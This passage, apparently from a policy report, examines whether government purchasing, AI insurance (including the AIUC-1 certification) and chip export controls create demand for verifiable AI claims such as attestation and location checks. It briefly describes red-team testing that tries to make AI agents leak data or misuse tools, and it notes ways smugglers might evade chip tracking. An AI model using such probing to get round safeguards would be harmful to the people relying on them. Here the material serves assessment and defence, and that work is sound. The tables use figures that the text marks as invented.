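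Certification may still improve security. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, used software to analyse 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, and found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. This correlation may exist only because careful companies choose stricter requirements. Certificates also give buyers a public record of what the laboratory examined, although Janovsky and colleagues found it hard to work out from those records which products a newly discovered flaw affected.

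In 2024, researchers published another serious flaw in Infineon's chips, called EUCLEAK, which lets someone with physical access to a chip recover a signing key. The flaw had gone undetected through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years. Some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency had to be recertified with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

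Outside researchers found both flaws. Nemec and colleagues did so by studying statistical patterns in many keys taken from smartcards, without taking a chip apart. A government that bought AI verification tools could require sellers to supply samples to independent researchers and let them publish what they find. FIPS 140 created a large market for products that pass a fixed set of tests, but a buyer who wants tools that resist attack also has to pay people to try to break them.

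### Could one buyer create the market?

The case for relying on the American government as a single buyer starts with its size. It is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Most of the cost of a verification tool comes from designing and testing it. If federal contracts paid for that work, the seller could offer the same tool to banks and hospitals for little more than the cost of running it. The government could also buy verification tools before they were cheap enough for ordinary customers, and other buyers might copy its requirements.

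NIST's *Archived Notices* explains that the programme tests modules from any country, but that a certificate doesn't override a 2018 law restricting federal business with certain named companies. One of those companies, the Chinese surveillance camera maker Hikvision, had a module under review in November 2026, presumably because it expects other customers to value the certificate.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers write frontier AI audits into government purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. An agency could then refuse to buy from a developer that hadn't had an audit, even if no law required one. Whether this helped toolmakers would depend on the audit level the agency chose, since the lower levels need no cryptographic records.

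Exemptions could remove many of the most valuable customers from this market. The December memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The agencies that run them have other rules, and they probably have the most reason to want tools that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. The memo also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and it doesn't require agencies to apply its terms to models they get under a free, open-source licence. GSA's June draft left out some AI built into common commercial products. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they give sellers several ways to reach government users without producing stronger evidence.

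Government sales may also be too small to change how a frontier AI company runs its main service. Some validated products, such as encrypted police radios, are made largely for public bodies, but leading AI companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers. A company could add attestation to a separate government edition and leave the ordinary one unchanged. Many more companies sell FIPS 140-validated products than develop frontier AI, with dozens of vendors on the November list alone. If six frontier developers each paid $200,000 for a similar validation, they would spend $1.2 million in total and might not need to repeat it for several years.

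The hardest problem is that the government may need the best models more than their developers need the government's business. If only three or four companies sell a model that can do a job, an agency that insists on terms they dislike may end up with a worse model or none. An agency can much more easily replace a cryptography vendor that refuses testing.

GSA's clause shows how sellers can use their position. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes substantial pushback from industry, after which the revised draft protected trade secrets from the documentation duties and limited what a vendor would owe if the government ended a contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the changes, including a narrower licence for the government, but also asked for a phased timetable and relief from "unworkable" duties for developers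 of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These disputes were mostly about ownership, liability and paperwork. Requiring continuous attestation would cost sellers more and would probably meet stronger resistance.

Vendors would be more likely to accept requirements that are cheap to meet and reveal no secrets. An agency could, for example, ask for the hash of the tested model, and for a signed report from the chip whenever the vendor loads a model for government use. Vendors that already run their models on chips that can produce such reports would find this harder to refuse than an inspection of their weights.

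## What insurers ask AI companies to show

An insurer that covers an AI system has to pay when the system causes certain kinds of harm, so it has its own reason to check the company's claims about that system. If technical proof helped the insurer tell safer customers from riskier ones, it could charge less to companies that supplied the proof, or refuse to cover those that didn't. A few specialist insurers already examine AI systems before they offer cover, but they mostly ask for test results, documents and audits rather than technical proof. Many larger insurers are excluding AI from their policies altogether.

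### How a premium could pay for proof

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose many companies sell AI agents that process orders, and a serious failure costs any of them $5 million. Half the companies always run the version that passed their safety tests, and each has a 1% chance of such a failure per year. The other half switch to untested versions, and each has a 3% chance. The insurer charges the expected loss plus 40% to cover its costs and profit.

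| What the insurer knows | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot tell the two groups apart | 2% on average | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| The company has proved that it runs the tested version | 1% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| The company is one of those that switch | 3% | $150,000 | $210,000 |

A careful company that can prove which version it runs saves $70,000 a year. If the proof costs $20,000, the company comes out $50,000 ahead, but at $80,000 it would keep paying the average premium. Once the careful companies have left the shared price, the others have to pay $210,000, so they too have a reason to run the tested version and prove it. (A company deciding what to pay for proof would also count fines and lost sales.)

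An insurer could instead refuse to cover any company without the proof. This would matter most to companies whose customers insist on insurance. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber policies. A developer that needs this coverage would weigh the price of the proof against its contracts, which are probably worth far more than a discount.

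Some car insurers give discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Like a chip that signs reports, the device produces evidence that the customer doesn't write. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept this monitoring, and then became 30% safer.

The AI example assumes that the insurer knows the 1% and 3% figures. With few past losses to study, it would have to guess, and a cautious insurer would offer a smaller discount. The example also leaves out a cheaper way to learn which version a company runs, which is to ask on the application form. If the insurer finds after a loss that the answer was false, it may be able to refuse the claim. Such an insurer may care more about a reliable record after an accident than a proof before one. A tamper-evident log would suit it better than a zero-knowledge proof and cost much less.

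### The spread of AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers often paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Insurers call this "silent AI" and dislike it because they never priced the risk and because one fault can cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

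In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. Insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate.

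The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. It found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of these were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had all filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

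These counts of regulatory filings don't show how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer may file an exclusion and never attach it to a policy. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), expected the filings to lead to wider use of the exclusions but said that insurers were still deciding what to exclude.

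Some insurers, particularly in Britain, have instead added explicit cover for AI risks. *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Beazley added terms to its cyber policies covering regulatory allegations over a company's use of AI, and income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system. CFC made a similar change for intellectual property, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026).

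Exclusions don't create demand for proof by themselves. An insurer that excludes AI losses doesn't have to pay for them, so it has little reason to ask which model a customer runs. Toolmakers benefit only if the customer notices the gap in coverage, wants to fill it, finds a policy that does, and has to supply technical evidence to get it.

Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence to insurers, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost cover without knowing it. Some may not need a new policy, because cyber, property or directors' insurance may still cover some AI losses, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Companies can also accept the risk, especially if their customers don't ask about insurance.

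Replacement coverage can also be hard to find. When ISO excluded cyber risks from standard policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. For AI, Trades Coverage found no replacement among "admitted" products, the ordinary kind that American state regulators oversee most closely. The alternatives come mainly from specialists, several backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

### What the specialist policies require

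The specialists ask for very different amounts of evidence.

| Seller | Highest reported limit | Evidence or information used |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo | $8.5 million | Broad facts about the business, the AI application and the company that supplies the model |
| Mosaic, with Munich Re | 15 million (euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars) | Assessment with Munich Re's tools for evaluating AI risk |
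| Armilla | $25 million | Independent certification of the AI system and a risk report |
| AIUC | – | Certification against AIUC-1, with an audit and repeated technical tests |

Testudo is the quickest, and its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it could give a price within an hour using "high-level factors". It also analyses American lawsuits to learn which uses of AI lead to claims. Neither requires access to the customer's model. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's* reports an $8.5 million limit, which helps explain the approach, because inspecting each small customer in detail might cost more than the losses it prevented.

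Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it first reviews how the customer developed the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to do worse than promised. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. Slides from Munich Re (2023) also list stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.

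A proof of accuracy would fit best in this part of the market, because Munich Re prices a measurable property. But Munich Re asks for a review and performance data, not a cryptographic proof, and a customer willing to share these in confidence does not need one.

The policy that Munich Re and Mosaic launched in February 2026 has "parametric-style automatic triggers", according to The Royal Gazette, meaning it pays when performance misses a defined mark, even if there has been no cyberattack or system failure. If customers measured their own performance, they could collect money by falsely reporting a bad score. The insurer would then have good reason to want records that customers couldn't alter.

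Armilla AI (2026) includes a risk report and an independent certification of the system with each policy. It has carried out more than 500 AI evaluations, so it has results to compare a new customer's with. Its announcement doesn't make clear whether the certificate identifies one exact model or would remain valid after an update.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

The most direct link between evidence and insurance comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that now works with the American accountants' institute. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, contains 51 requirements on matters such as data leaks, harmful outputs and human oversight. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding platform to obtain the certificate. Customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, according to *Lovable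 gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment of an AI agent against the AIUC-1 standard, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and helps the company fix any gaps. It then tests the agent with realistic attempts to make it leak data, misuse its tools or produce false answers. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, companies with safer systems get better insurance terms, and those with riskier systems must fix the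 problems before they can get cover.

This is much stronger evidence than a signed questionnaire, and it shows that some companies will take technical tests to get a certificate and insurance. But the evidence still comes from people who inspect a system at particular times. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, so a company could pass in January, change its model in February and not face another test until April. With a signed chip report, the insurer could learn about the change on the day it happened.

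The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises other concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data it covers. The company also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it, so it earns more if more companies pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

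AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would bear the losses on the agents they had approved. This is a better safeguard than an ordinary auditor has, but its strength depends on how AIUC and the Lloyd's insurers behind it split each loss. If AIUC earned most of its income from selling certificates and policies, and other insurers paid most of the claims, it would still have a reason to approve too many agents.

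### The experience of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it also covers a new and fast-changing technical risk. Cyber insurers usually ask for fairly basic controls: a second login step besides the password, prompt fixes for known software flaws, and programs that watch each machine for signs of an attack. A company can list all of these on a form, so underwriting can spread good habits without creating much demand for proof that companies follow them.

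There is little firm evidence that insurance has made policyholders more secure. Trout, who thinks insurers can reduce harm in the right conditions, found few studies of any kind of insurance that could establish whether buying it reduces losses for either cautious or overconfident customers. He writes that cyber insurers have so far struggled to coordinate security investments, even though one company's weak security can endanger others. Ransomware cover may also encourage attackers, who can expect an insured victim to pay.

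Insurers can't easily tell which defences deserve a discount, partly because they lack good data. Attackers change their methods, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's, and insurers have only begun to pool their records through two industry groups.

Competition makes it as hard for insurers as for auditors to keep strict requirements, since many customers will prefer an insurer that accepts a form to one that demands an expensive inspection. The stricter insurer may not benefit from what it learns, because rivals can copy its safety advice, as Trout's earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains. Critics also accuse insurers in general of underpricing policies to win market share.

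Cyber insurers have sometimes discouraged good records. Trout cites research by legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information to reduce companies' legal liability, even though this can increase the risk of harm. Insurers could have the same reason to discourage tamper-evident logs, which could help a victim win damages that the insurer would have to pay.

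The defences that cyber insurers ask about wouldn't help much with AI either. Kenneally studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from April 2025 to March 2026, and judged that no standard cyber defence would have helped in 329 of them and that the defences would have helped only partly in the other 28. Her company would benefit if insurers decided they needed new evidence, and publicly reported incidents may not resemble insurance claims. But her explanation is convincing, because a login check can establish who is using a system but not whether the system's answer is right.

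Proof that a company runs the tested model has the same limitation. In the invented example above, it halved the premium only because running an untested version tripled the chance of failure. If most losses came from approved models giving wrong or discriminatory answers, insurers would care more about the quality of the tests than about this proof.

### Could insurers act as regulators?

AIUC's founders think insurers will do for AI what they did for earlier dangerous technologies. In Fortune (2025), they pointed to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the laboratories that test electrical appliances, and car insurers' crash tests. Trout, who works for AIUC but received no money from it for this research, adds that insurers inspect nuclear power plants and that car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

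His argument is more limited than these examples suggest, because he expects insurers to do the most good where other pressures on companies are weak, mainly for rare and very large accidents that harm people who aren't customers. AI developers are racing for market share, founders may be overconfident, and each developer has too little reason to pay for safety research that also benefits its rivals. An insurer that covered a few developers for huge losses could justify the cost of inspecting each one closely, because a single accident would be so expensive.

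But Trout thinks this is unlikely to happen without government action. He recommends a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages one specialised insurer to form, ideally owned by the developers it covers. With no competitors, the insurer would keep the benefit of its own research. The law would also prevent a developer from setting up its own private insurer, because that arrangement would leave nobody outside the company with a reason to check it. Such an insurer as Trout recommends could become a serious customer for attestation, training records and perhaps accounts of computing use.

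So far, more evidence supports the opposing view that insurers will exclude AI, limit what they pay, or set prices from a few rough facts. Exclusions have spread quickly, Testudo can price a policy within an hour, and the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, reports that new AI terms typically come with conditions or lower payment limits. But it also reports that some insurers now examine customers' AI systems in a way that resembles a technical audit.

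Kenneally finds that the policies on sale mostly cover frequent losses of limited size. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for a kind of loss these policies don't cover, and sees much less potential for them to improve safety where losses are frequent and limited, partly because customers and courts already put pressure on companies. Insurance could therefore create a modest market for testing AI agents while doing little about the riskiest work of frontier developers.

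### Losses too large to insure

The size of insurance policies limits how far insurance could support tools for an international agreement. Armilla offers coverage of up to $25 million, one-sixtieth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle authors' copyright claims. The largest property and liability policies of any kind appear to be worth a few billion dollars, according to Trout, and usually protect airlines or nuclear operators.

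A disaster large enough to matter between rival states could cost far more. Lloyd's has described a scenario in which a major cyberattack costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, roughly a thousand times the size of those policies and more than any insurer's capital. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to buy better evidence about the part of a loss it could never pay.

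Insurers also exclude much of this harm regardless of its size. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and companies can't buy insurance against their own deliberate attacks. Even Trout's specialised insurer, which would cover accidents, wouldn't cover a government that secretly trained a forbidden model, because the government would be deliberately breaking its agreement. The insurer would therefore have no reason to look for the model.

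## Chip location checks bought to satisfy export controls

American export controls on AI chips depend on a claim that is hard to check, namely that each chip is still in the country where the exporter said it would be. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, often through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them on. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure could be very different, because researchers have to infer it from the schemes investigators have caught.

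Chip location checks are the closest thing so far to a real-world test of the theory that regulatory compliance can create a market for verifiable AI claims. Congress may soon make the checks a legal duty, and the claim being checked, that a chip is not in China, is either true or false. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has a tool for this and plans to require some of its customers to use it. But the market is unusual because those customers will get the tool free from the company that sells them the chips.

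### How a chip can show where it is

The usual proposal for locating an AI chip is to time a message. Satellite positioning, which phones use, doesn't work well for AI chips because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

An operator sets up *landmark servers* in known places. In a typical design, a landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip replied, and measures the round-trip time. This is a form of attestation in which the signed report identifies the chip rather than the software running on it.

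The maximum distance follows from the speed of light, which is about 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, and even at the speed of light, a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,000 / 300, or about 13.3 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in mainland China. It is probably much closer than 900 km, since signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run in a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

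Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is much better evidence of its location than a slow one. A reply after 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a busy network. The operator can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, or add a second landmark to narrow the possible locations, since the chip has to be within range of both.

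The check depends on the signature as much as the timing, because without a signature any computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and report accuracy of up to 100% in small-scale tests.

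### A law that might accept paperwork

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already proposed timing checks that need only new software. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

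A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was higher. It assumed 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, even the upper figure is only $12.50 per chip a year, but it excludes the cost of investigating chips that seem to be in the wrong place.

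The Chip Security Act has become more lenient. The original version gave 180 days to implement it. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism must enable reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", and periodic visits to the buyer's site can qualify.

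Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. "Attestations" here seems to mean a company's own statements, not signed reports from a processor. The bill might therefore let a company comply with paperwork, even though a machine can largely establish where a chip is. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman also objects to "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler who knows roughly when the inspectors will come can move the evidence first.

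The chip industry opposed the bill from early on. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, complained in July 2025 of "burdensome" tracking requirements, and in March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In June 2026, three companies that hope to sell the checks, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC News report. The companies argued that better checks would also help chip makers, through faster export approvals and larger contracts.

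The Chip Security Act is not yet law. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers have considered attaching to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was still to come. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) objects that putting the Act in such a large bill inhibits debate about it.

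### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as what was then optional software for customers to monitor their chips. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the tool uses the chips' confidential computing features and can indicate which country a chip is in. When Reuters asked, Nvidia confirmed this but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

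On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the required measures. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

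This is one man's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with other evidence. While planning his own bill, Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

It also fits Nvidia's later announcement, on 30 November, that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that rent out chips for AI. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records feed into audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

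In March, a trade association called mandatory tracking potentially infeasible. Eight months later, its best-known member was imposing a form of tracking on its customers, before any law required it. Work on the AI Act's standards has gone far more slowly, which suggests that a serious threat of legislation can make a company act much faster than a vague duty with a late deadline.

However, Nvidia was under several pressures at once. Chief executive Jensen Huang was due to face Congress the day after the announcement, and lawmakers wanted answers about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. The Commerce Department had also just tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Chip Security Act probably contributed, but nobody outside Nvidia can say how much.

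Nvidia's requirement is also easier to meet than the bill's. The bill would apply to every covered chip sent abroad, whoever ends up with it, while Nvidia's requirement applies to cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that plans to disappear after one purchase has no reason to install the software. Nvidia's requirement now covers 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number smugglers may have moved into China in two years.

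The software reports only on chips that someone has enrolled, which is the completeness problem again. IAPS suggested combining timing checks with a central registry of chips. With a list of every exported chip, regulators could at least see which ones had never reported or had stopped reporting, though such a chip might only be broken or in a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet.

### When the location is right and the user is wrong

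A chip can stay where it should be and still do work for a Chinese company. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run regional services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The landmark server would record the same delay in both cases.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a separate rule requiring overseas data centres to get an American licence before supplying more than a set amount of computing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

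Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs, to see who will use its chips. A neocloud could leave a customer off the list or name a subsidiary whose Chinese owner isn't obvious. Nvidia therefore has a partly technical check on where a chip is, but it relies on the neocloud's declaration for who benefits from the chip, which matters at least as much to an export-control agency.

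### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most careful assessment of these methods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in September 2026. It judges location methods by whether they are accurate and secure against cheating, and whether regulators can verify the result and repeat the check.

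Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing checks currently meet all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on a chip's network connections all fall short on security, and some have other faults too.

Fleet Intelligence seems to combine two methods. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses signal delay and telemetry, which is data that the servers report about themselves. The delay measurements resemble the method that CSET favours, while the telemetry is closer to inventory software. Whether the tool would pass CSET's security test therefore depends on how much it relies on each method and on who runs the servers that measure the delay.

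The CSET researchers compared timing checks with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is fairly strong because it held across so many combinations of them. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious readings, because a late reply doesn't prove a crime.

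CSET concludes that regulators could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET also warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

One shortcoming is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Over fibre, 20 miles adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, so even a slight network delay can cause an error that large. The checks can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres, and they can't reliably show whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the water in southern Malaysia.

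CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that the industry can test them, and would then let BIS decide whether to mandate one. It also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, the timing servers should belong to an independent operator certified by BIS. Under Nvidia's plan, by contrast, Nvidia supplies the chips, the keys inside them and the software that checks them.

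### A free tool and the companies that would sell one

Fleet Intelligence is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds will use it because Nvidia decides who gets its chips, which are in short supply. Nvidia had reportedly already applied similar pressure in Southeast Asia by requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

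Chip buyers pay for the location software indirectly, since Nvidia presumably funds it from its sales, but nobody chooses it for its strength. Nvidia needs the software to be good enough to reassure Congress. However, every smuggled chip it finds brings Nvidia bad press, and a more intrusive tool might put off honest customers. These incentives give Nvidia little reason to build a tool that could withstand a determined government, though they don't mean it will build a weak one.

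A free tool from the chip maker also leaves less room for independent sellers such as GeoComply. Their best opportunity may be to become the independent operator that CSET recommends. If IAPS's later estimate of server costs is about right, the basic service would be worth $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But most of the fees would pay for renting and maintaining servers, which does little to make the chips harder to tamper with.

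Lucid Computing offers a broader product whose receipts cover the model as well as the location, so a data-centre operator could use the same evidence for export controls and for customers worried about the EU AI Act. That gives it a better chance against a free location tool, which can't show a bank which model scored its borrowers. But any outside seller that relies on a chip's signed reports also has to trust the chip maker's keys, so buying from an independent company removes only part of the dependence on Nvidia.

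Lucid's research arm has a testbed, unlike anything in Nvidia's announcement, but government money pays for the attacks run there. Lucid's sales may help keep the company and its engineers in business, but so far they are weak evidence that compliance customers will pay for the attacks.

### How the tool looks from Beijing

Chinese regulators objected to tracking long before Nvidia required it of anyone. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the company's chips. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that the chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The accusation concerned the H20, which Nvidia sold to Chinese customers.

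Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that timing checks need neither, since they measure only how long a reply takes and don't reveal the data a chip is processing. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill of the same name, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring one, so a chip maker would still be free to add one.

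The Chinese regulator also had some reason to connect tracking with remote shutdown, because American lawmakers have done so themselves. Foster's original plan, as he described it to Reuters, would have had regulators write rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026, he said he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require operators to have a licence for advanced chips, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified it. A Chinese official could reasonably see the location check as a first step toward such controls.

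China had other motives for complaining. It wants its companies to depend less on American chips, and public doubts about Nvidia help Chinese rivals such as Huawei. In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Even if China's security worry is insincere, buyers in other countries could come to share it. If they then choose untracked chips, American regulators will learn less about where AI computing takes place.

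The arrangement gives China no information in return. An American company supplies the software and the keys, and an American agency audits the records. Even if rival governments could trust the same hardware, the checks cover the wrong chips for an agreement between them. China would want to count the chips in American data centres, but the bill covers only chips sent abroad. The United States would want to count the chips that Huawei makes, which don't carry Nvidia's keys.

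## Whether companies that must comply pay for strong proof

The third premise of the market argument is that enough companies would buy proof even where a signature might suffice, or that the rules would require them to. Nvidia's cloud customers will get their location tool free, so their use of it is little evidence of what companies would pay for proof. The fourth premise is that the companies' spending would make the tools stronger. But a company can have good reasons to buy proof and no reason to care how well it resists cheating, particularly if the company itself is the most likely to cheat.

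### When proof is worth its price

A company gains by buying proof instead of documents when

*C* < *P* + *I* + *V* + *S*.

Here *C* is how much more proof costs per year than documents, *P* is the fall in expected penalties, *I* the fall in insurance premiums, *V* the expected profit from contracts the company wins only because it has proof, and *S* the fall in expected losses from leaked secrets. An expected penalty is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, so a large fine that regulators almost never impose adds little to *P*.

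The figures below are invented. The small provider sells a scoring model to banks and has a turnover of $5 million. The frontier developer has a turnover of $20 billion and regularly lets outsiders test its models.

| Yearly amount (illustrative) | Small provider | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of proof (*C*) | $60,000 | $5 million |
| Lower expected penalties (*P*) | $750: the chance of a $150,000 fine falls by half a percentage point | $500,000: the chance of a $100 million fine falls by half a percentage point |
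| Lower premiums (*I*) | $2,000 | $300,000 |
| Contracts won (*V*) | $10,000: a 5% chance of $200,000 in extra profit | $2 million: a 2% chance of $100 million in extra profit |
| Secrets kept (*S*) | $2,000: the chance of a $2 million loss falls by 0.1 points | $4 million: the chance of a $4 billion loss falls by 0.1 points |
| Total gain | $14,750 | $6.8 million |

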